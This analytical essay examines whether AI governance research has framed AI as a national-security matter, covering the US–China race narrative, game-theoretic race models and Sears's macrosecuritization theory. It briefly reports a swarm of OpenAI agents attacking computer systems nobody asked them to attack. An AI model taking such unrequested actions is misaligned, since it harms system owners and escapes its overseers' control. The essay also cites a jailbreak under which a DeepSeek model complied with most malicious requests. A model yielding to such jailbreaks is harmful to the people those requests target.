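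### Correcting a classifier: an invented example

Tens of thousands of papers are too many to code by hand, so researchers would probably train a classifier, a program that learns from hand-coded examples how to sort papers. As an invented example, suppose that the classifier flags 30 percent of papers as containing a securitizing move. Suppose also that, in tests on hand-coded papers, it flags 85 percent of the papers that contain one (a sensitivity of 0.85) and correctly passes over 90 percent of those that don't (a specificity of 0.90).

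The flagged papers are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75

or about 27 percent. In 1,000 papers, the program would flag 227 correctly and 73 by mistake, and would miss 40.

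The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Often they don't, and the raw count can then be badly wrong. One of Ghosh and Loustaunau's classifiers had a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.77 for whole articles. At those rates, it would flag about 26 percent of their collection, nearly four times the share that the annotators found. Another classifier caught only a quarter of the articles with the frame and would flag less than 4 percent of the collection, well below the annotators' share.

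The corrected figure also depends on how well the researchers know the error rates. In the invented example, the true share would be 21 percent if the specificity were 0.85 and 31 percent if it were 0.95. Measuring a specificity of 0.90 to within five points takes about 140 hand-coded papers that contain no securitizing move. The researchers should repeat that check for different years because vocabulary changes, and a program trained on papers from 2018 may misclassify papers about superintelligence from 2026.

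### New authors or changed minds: an invented example

If the share of papers about national security doubles, existing researchers may have changed what they write about, or new organizations that always wrote about security may have joined the field. The figures in this table are invented too.

| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from security think tanks | 10% | 30% |
| Share of think-tank papers about security | 80% | 80% |
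| Share of other authors' papers about security | 10% | 15% |
| Share of all papers about security | 17% | 34.5% |

Security papers made up 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 10 = 17 percent of the total in 2018 and 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 15 = 34.5 percent in 2024, a rise of 17.5 points. To divide such a rise between its two causes, demographers use averages across the two dates. The think tanks' share of papers grew by 20 points, and the security share of their papers was on average 67.5 points higher than that of other authors' papers (80 minus 12.5). The changed composition of the field therefore accounts for 0.20 × 67.5 = 13.5 points. The remaining 4 points come from other authors, who wrote 80 percent of the papers on average and whose security share rose by 5 points.

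In this example, the field looks twice as concerned with security, although most of its earlier members barely changed. The increase mostly reflects a change in who works in the field rather than existing researchers embracing national security. Funders may still have contributed to it, since new think tanks depend on their money. The same method could compare senior researchers with junior ones, or authors in Washington with those elsewhere. Following the same authors over time would better show whether individuals changed their minds.

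### Grants, jobs and listeners

Funding data would help explain a change in the field's composition, but the results depend on how grants are categorized. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET, for example, would count as AI safety spending if grants were sorted by the funder's label, but as national security spending if they were sorted by recipient. Researchers should publish both versions and report the share of grants as well as the share of money, because a few large payments can dominate the total. Public grant records also leave out most government contracts, which matter greatly at RAND.

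Job moves are harder to count. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles to track 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. About 80 percent were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, though Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition. Clay doesn't report how many went to defence departments or intelligence agencies. The same profiles could show some of these moves, but people with sensitive jobs may not list them.

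Movement in the other direction matters just as much. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page of biographies from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes Yvette Bourcicot, who was a senior US Army official before becoming a fellow. Researchers could code such biographies by the date and direction of each move, as long as they include everyone in the field and not only the people who moved. Co-authorship would add evidence of closer ties. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used it to study the distance between two research communities, because writing a paper together is a clearer sign of engagement than a citation. Citations can mislead as a measure of ties because an author may cite a Pentagon strategy only to criticize it.

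None of these measures would show whether anyone in government accepted what the researchers wrote. That would require studying the audience. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed what 21 witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. It examined industry influence, but researchers could use the same approach to compare think-tank witnesses' claims with what senators later proposed.

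Surveys are another option. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026 for its *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these, 72 percent ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the three greatest threats to American national security. They may have formed this view from researchers, intelligence reports or the news. A later round could ask them what they had read and which emergency measures they would support.

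## Is there a US–China AI race, and who promoted the idea?

The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. "Race" could mean at least four things. American and Chinese companies may be competing for customers, and the two armed forces may be competing to use AI in war. Each country may be trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the superhuman AI that might follow it, before the other does. And whoever gets there first may gain an advantage so large that the other never recovers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and it is easy to prove one and then argue as if all four were true.

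### Markets and armies

Chinese companies compete for customers. According to the commentary in The Wire China, by 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the world standard for models that anyone can download, and American companies, including OpenAI, changed their plans for such models in response. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through the economy, and China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

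This kind of competition may have no lasting winner. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI products show few network effects, the advantages that a product such as a telephone system gains as more people use it. Customers switch models over price or convenience, and the leading laboratories overtake one another every month or so. Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could still build a durable advantage.

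The military competition is real too. Chinese strategists hope that "intelligentization", their word for building armed forces around AI, will let China's military catch up with and then surpass America's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military has bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

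It is harder to say who is ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a better model doesn't produce drones on its own, because people still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. One country could lead in cyberattacks while the other leads in robotics. The point about production applies less to hacking than to drones, because a model that finds flaws in software needs no new factory. Anthropic expects governments to be able to use such abilities within weeks.

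### Is China trying to build AGI first?

China's public plans give little sign of a race to AGI. The AI Plus programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a large state project would require. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, according to The Wire China, and some prominent Chinese scientists think AI would first need a body that can act on the physical world.

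Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also see Washington's decision to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing either. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes in his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China did announce in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries are rivals, so his claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests.

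Public plans can't rule out a secret programme. A more serious difficulty is that countries can race without a state project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but American companies are pursuing AGI mainly with private money. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build it too. The claim that China is not racing to AGI is therefore well supported if it refers to the Communist Party's published priorities, but much weaker if it refers to Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

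The main disadvantage of Chinese AI companies is a shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much total computing power as China, and that this was worth one to two years of progress. Yet by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, Chinese models had trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, less than the difference in computing power alone would predict.

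Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones through talent, but also through smuggled and rented chips and distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If distillation explains much of the closeness, the seven-month gap is less alarming than it looks, because a company that copies the leader can stay close behind for years without being able to overtake it. If efficient engineering explains it, Chinese companies could take the lead once they had enough chips. There isn't enough public evidence to determine how much each contributes.

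### A prize without a finish line

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". The case for winning at almost any cost still depends on something like it.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no equivalent of the first Moon landing, after which one side has won. Weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, so a lead is temporary unless its holder uses it to disable the rival for good. That would mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it permanently, or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that officials who mean this by "winning" should say so openly.

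They also argue that a leader who speeds up can help its rival speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to work on. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

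Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because others can't copy their factories and skills from a paper. AI depends both on algorithms, which spread to competitors, and on the ability to make chips, which mostly doesn't. Anthropic argues that a hardware lead can become a general one, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

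AI that improves AI is the most likely way for the leader of an AI race to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure of capability doubles every twelve months and the follower is seven months behind. The leader is then about 1.5 times as capable (2 to the power 7/12). If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lag makes the leader about 11 times as capable (2 to the power 7/2). An advantage of that size might let the leader do something irreversible. But if a shortage of chips or electricity soon stopped progress, the follower would reach the same level seven months later and the gap would close.

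Arbel and Tokson expect the ceiling, because diminishing returns are normal in technology. They add that China, which leads in making solar panels, may have the advantage in electricity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His report makes the fast phase in this example more plausible, but it doesn't show how long such a phase would last, and the decisive prize depends on its length.

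### The case for staying ahead

Amodei has made the most developed argument for an American lead. He called his 2024 plan for democracies to outbuild their rivals an "entente" strategy and, according to Transformer, credited it to a draft from RAND. Under the plan, authoritarian governments would be offered a share of the benefits if they liberalized, and those that refused would face a coalition with a superior military. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he turned to AI's dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He also listed AI companies among the risks, immediately after authoritarian governments.

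This position doesn't assume that the race will end. Anthropic's own paper objects that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. The paper's main concern is repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI might remove that need. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition and other surveillance against minorities in Xinjiang and sells such technology abroad. The paper also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

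Anthropic also defends an American lead on safety grounds. It argues that when two rivals are level, their companies have more reason to skip tests and their governments to avoid regulation, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure. Chinese developers' safety record gives this worry some support. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that, under a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

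In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued for slowing down. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in its own development and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with China.

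But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down on their own by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Communist Party, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says those projects would either risk losing control of their AI or, if they kept control, be able to dominate democracies militarily.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger of something going seriously wrong. A seven-month lead would not allow a delay that long, which helps explain why he wants both a slowdown and tight chip controls. This calculation may be too pessimistic, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If each month of American delay slowed China by half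 a month, the United States could delay for fourteen months before losing a seven-month lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and again called for both coordination with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls".

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. That seems unfair, since Amodei presents these as two possible outcomes and fears both. Bauschard's better objection is that Amodei doesn't explain how having the best model would let a country dominate others by force. Several of those other countries have nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could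 protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, objects to Anthropic's timetable and asks why it changed. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's 2026 paper focuses on 2028. A delay of a year or two is small for a forecast of this kind, but it matters more for a policy justified mainly by the claim that little time is left to act.

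### Who told the story

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, an early warning about race rhetoric, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the rhetoric and an actual race as separate dangers. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also recognized that the rhetoric had some basis in fact, including China's new ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of skilled people.

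By then some companies were already citing Chinese competition to argue for government funding or against regulation. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, at a Senate hearing held after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

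The most detailed account of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, on which Liu based much of the Transformer article. The companies it covers had quite different aims. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant total spending, the claim is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of billions that American companies have put into data centres. Scale sells AI services to the Pentagon and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, another defence contractor, made similar warnings. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Companies and investors also cited the race to oppose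 particular safety laws.

The paper's authors have interests too. Hashim edits Transformer, and Open Philanthropy supports both that publication and the centre where Liu works. Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticized the race narrative since 2018. People who want stricter AI regulation also gain if the China argument becomes less persuasive. However, the paper lists CSET and RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, among the organizations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Most of its examples are public statements that anyone can check.

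These examples show that companies used the race story and often stood to profit from it, but they are weaker evidence that companies created Washington's belief in a race. Congress and the Pentagon's contractors reacted to China's 2017 AI plan within about a year, and officials such as Tarun Chhabra had studied Chinese power before they worked on AI. Some executives may also believe what they say about the race.

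AI governance researchers contributed to the narrative of a US–China AI race more through ideas than through lobbying. Bostrom supplied the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, and Amodei apparently drew his proposal for an entente from a RAND draft. Aschenbrenner told a wide audience that the free world's survival was at stake. But some of the narrative's earliest and most persistent critics came from the same small field.

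### How a belief in a race can start one

Belief in an AI race can set off the kind of security dilemma that worried Wæver. Officials in one country fund more AI and restrict chip sales because they fear falling behind. Officials in the other see the spending and restrictions but can't see the motives behind them, so they prepare for the worst, which confirms the first group's fear. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

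The table uses invented numbers to show when this can happen. In this example, each country either holds back or races, and each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country believes there is a probability p that its rival is racing, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is below one third.

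If neither country is racing but American officials wrongly put the chance that China is racing at one half, they will decide to race. Chinese officials will notice, raise their own estimate above one third and race as well. Both countries then end up with 2 instead of 4, and the Americans may take China's response as proof that they were right from the start. A country that makes the opposite mistake, and holds back while its rival races, gets 0.

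If the prize were decisive, so that racing alone was worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and correcting a false belief would not help. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic seems to have something like it in mind when it warns, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that during a pause "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It adds that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos.

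Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to value racing less. First, the United States might lose. Second, a race might lead to war, for instance if Beijing saw American AI rapidly improving itself and feared being at Washington's mercy soon, though they doubt that either nuclear power would attack the other over activity that looked harmless. Third, both governments might lose control of the AI, and finishing first would then gain a country nothing. Anyone who thinks loss of control is likely would lower both numbers in the bottom row of the table. If those numbers fall far enough, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival who is racing.

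The dilemma is easiest to see in the contest over chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect that could reach the Taiwan Strait, although China was subsidizing its chip industry before the controls began. The dilemma is less evident in the contest for AGI. Beijing's five-year plan, published in March 2026 after almost a decade of race talk in Washington, contained no national drive to build AGI. After the release of Mythos the following month, however, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

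## Does protecting the nation get in the way of protecting humanity?

Governments that fear losing an AI race may neglect dangers that threaten both sides, such as losing control of the technology. Nathan Alexander Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought great powers had repeatedly made this mistake since the atomic bomb. In *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020), he argued that security policy should start from the survival of humanity, a goal he called existential security, because people can now cause the collapse of civilization or their own extinction. He also warned that policies designed to protect a nation could make these dangers worse.

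His doctoral dissertation asked why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died in a fire five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

Sears argued that because no institution has the authority to act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each of them, two accounts of a danger compete. What he called humanity securitization presents the technology or hazard as a threat to everyone and mutual restraint as the remedy, while national securitization presents a rival as a threat to the nation and strength as the remedy. When leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, macrosecuritization fails. Sears thought three conditions decided which account prevailed: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups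 influenced officials, and what leaders believed about the threats they faced.

Sears compared ten attempts to protect humanity and studied three of them closely: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He counted something as an attempt if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called it an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action. He considered the attempt a failure if states did not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

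Four of the ten attempts succeeded at least in part. They concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency" campaign, biodiversity loss, and AI.

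### The atomic bomb

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and negotiate over its control. Within two years the American government had proposed putting the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this episode for lessons about AI. The paper was published by AI governance researchers in Oxford, and its acknowledgements include Jason Matheny, who joined the White House the same month.

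The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to prepare an American proposal. Its expert consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed leaving only peaceful uses of atomic energy under national control.

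The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not stop countries from making bombs, so they wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have most of them if the agreement collapsed.

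Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version on 14 June. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). He was appealing on behalf of humanity, but he had also made the terms more favourable to the United States. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan of his own.

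| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The international authority | Private industry, with inspection or licensing | No international ownership |
| First steps | Set up the authority | Survey Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |
| Protection against cheating | Plants balanced among countries | Swift punishment, with no veto | National laws, with the veto kept |

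The table follows Zaidi and Dafoe. Carnegie Endowment (2005) instead describes the Baruch Plan as giving the authority ownership of uranium mines.

The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw without losing much. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed almost at once, and the Soviet Union could have used its veto in the Security Council to block any penalty for cheating. By the middle of 1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviets had similar motives. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries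 had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

The history supports part of Sears's theory. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable world agreement "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Because he controlled secret information about uranium supplies and the bomb, other officials found it hard to challenge him. He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last, which gave Truman less reason to compromise. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had made a much more accurate estimate in 1944, that other countries could catch up in about four years.

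But some supporters of the plan cared mainly about American power. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over the Soviets, and he also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department. Zaidi and Dafoe think such support can be crucial but disappears quickly. They also think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world. Even if both governments had sincerely wanted to protect humanity, they would have had to decide who disclosed or disarmed first.

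### Aschenbrenner's choice of threat

In 2024 Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher, applied Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness*, the essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner declared that superintelligence was a matter of national security. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security", six of "humanity" and seven of "existential". Three of the uses of "existential" described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to AI as a danger to humanity.

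Such counts are crude, but Aschenbrenner's own statements support Futerman's interpretation. The essay's referent object is the United States and, more broadly, "the free world", and its named enemy is China. The scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most was China or another adversary stealing an AI system able to automate AI research, just before AI began improving itself rapidly. He mentions humanity in the conclusion, after the free world. He also took only a few words to reject proposals to pause development. Futerman found this reasoning circular, since Aschenbrenner argues that America can't pause because it must win, and that it must win partly because it can't pause.

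Aschenbrenner could reply that an American lead is the way to protect humanity. The essay argued that a lead of one or two years, rather than a month or two, would leave time to make superintelligence safe. The United States could, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Aschenbrenner thought this problem was solvable.

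Futerman doubted that a government would use its lead for safety. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Washington would have to treat AI as a contest for national survival to gain the lead, and then stop treating it that way to use the lead for safety. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, although two historical examples can't prove that every government would behave the same way.

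Futerman also argued that experts could influence which account prevailed. Scientists had helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole and nuclear winter, though the atomic scientists lost to officials who favoured national power. AI safety researchers had more money than those scientists, and some already held influential posts, including Matheny at RAND and Paul Christiano at the American AI Safety Institute. Essays like Aschenbrenner's could therefore help create the dangerous contest they predicted. Some readers replied that perhaps only security officials could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously.

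There is less evidence that the essay had this effect. At the end of 2024, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) said that the case for a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. The US government's later decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China also suggests that Aschenbrenner's argument had not persuaded it.

### Restraint for selfish reasons

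*The Manhattan Trap*, which Futerman wrote with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, accepts two assumptions of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing dangerous for the country that does it.

A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult given the data centres, electricity and staff involved. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves,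 in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Tight security would not solve the problem, because rivals who couldn't keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more likely. Gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, and methods of control might not keep pace. Even if the AI stayed under control, the advantage the United States gained over China would also give the few people running the project overwhelming power over other Americans, including Congress and the courts, and this could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

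Katzke and Futerman also reply to Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is by definition a threat to every nation, so states that care about survival ought to remove it. They agree with the premise, but point out that a state may risk everyone's lives to avoid a more probable threat to itself.

In one hypothetical example, the American government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster for everyone. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the American government considers these outcomes equally bad. It decides to build because a 10 percent risk is lower than a 20 percent risk.

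Whether protecting the nation conflicts with protecting humanity depends partly on how careful and competent the rival is. Suppose also that China would lose control of a superintelligence one time in ten if it built one. If the United States held back, there would then be a 2 percent chance of disaster for humanity and an 18 percent chance of Chinese domination. A government concerned only with preventing a disaster for humanity would hold back, while one protecting the nation would build. But if China would lose control more than half the time, the risk to humanity would be lower if the United States built first, so both governments would build.

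An agreement could also change the government's decision without changing what it wants to protect. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent, even a government that cared only about American survival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, since holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.)

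If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above one ninth, so a government would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

That result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If a country that held back alone got −50 instead of 0, restraint would be worth 10q − 50(1 − q), and q would have to exceed 86 percent. Katzke and Futerman give defeat and a mutual race similar values because they think both threaten a country's survival. A reader who thinks a country could survive the race but not defeat would need far more trust in the rival before favoring restraint.

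Verification could provide some of that trust. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly because the project would be separate from the ordinary economy. That separation now looks doubtful, because private companies are pursuing superhuman AI alongside the commercial products that pay for it.

Their argument also weakens the strongest version of Futerman's earlier critique. If a government that cares only about its own country has good reasons to cooperate, national security need not lead to a race. Katzke and Futerman appealed to American readers' interest in national security in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). It cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war.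 Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, goes further, arguing that existential security will succeed only if states treat it as part of their own national interest.

### Definitions, causes and ten cases

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure to include an inadequate response to the danger. Futerman used this definition to argue that national securitization is dangerous "definitionally" if it causes macrosecuritization to fail. A reader objected that definitions can't prove facts about the world, and Futerman admitted the wording was poor.

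The theory doesn't have to be circular. Its causal claim is that governments respond inadequately because the national account of a danger prevails, and that could be false. But researchers have to identify the prevailing account without looking at the outcome. If they infer from the failure of the Baruch Plan that national securitization must have prevailed, no such failure could count against the theory. A fairer test would have coders who don't know the outcome classify what leaders said and wrote before each decision.

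Getting great powers to agree also doesn't guarantee that humanity will be safer. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, raised this problem in a tribute, *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023). Sears counted efforts to control biological weapons as a success, but the Soviet Union cheated on the convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thought that Sears had missed an excellent example of great-power cooperation, the control of missile defences. The 1972 treaty on those defences poses some difficulty for Sears's theory, because national-security reasoning helped produce it. Washington and Moscow accepted limits partly to preserve their ability to deter each other.

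The causal order is uncertain too. In Sears's theory, rivalry can affect how leaders describe a danger, since the balance of power is one of his three conditions. The events of 1946 fit that order well. A Soviet spy scandal broke in February, the powers clashed over Iran and Turkey, and Truman lost interest in international control as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Moscow. The national account of the bomb may have been largely a symptom of worsening relations. It probably also had some effect, because Groves's secrecy and his mistaken estimate encouraged Truman to think the United States could manage without an agreement.

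What states had to give up may explain some outcomes better than either rivalry or the language used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly required countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Giving up biological weapons was easier for states that could already deter attacks with nuclear ones. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy would have required the United States to surrender its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to stop trying to match it. A moratorium on superintelligence would also require the leading countries to give up something they value. Futerman thought it might still be easier than the Baruch Plan, because no country yet has a superintelligence to surrender.

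In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, a study of nuclear weapons and climate change, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) found that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent. Officials who have learned to live with a danger may fail to act even if they aren't thinking about a rival.

Ten cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Small changes in coding also affect the count. Reclassifying biological weapons as a failure would leave three successes out of ten, and then adding missile defence as a success would make it four out of eleven. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic period as essentially a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions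 rather than relying on the outcome. The case for counting AI as a failure was especially weak in 2022, when the largest decisions still lay ahead.

Sears's work supports reasonably well the narrower claim that officials who see a technology mainly as a way to defeat a rival have less reason to accept limits on it. It doesn't show that changing how they describe the technology would make them accept those limits while the rivalry continues.

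### Who would act for humanity?

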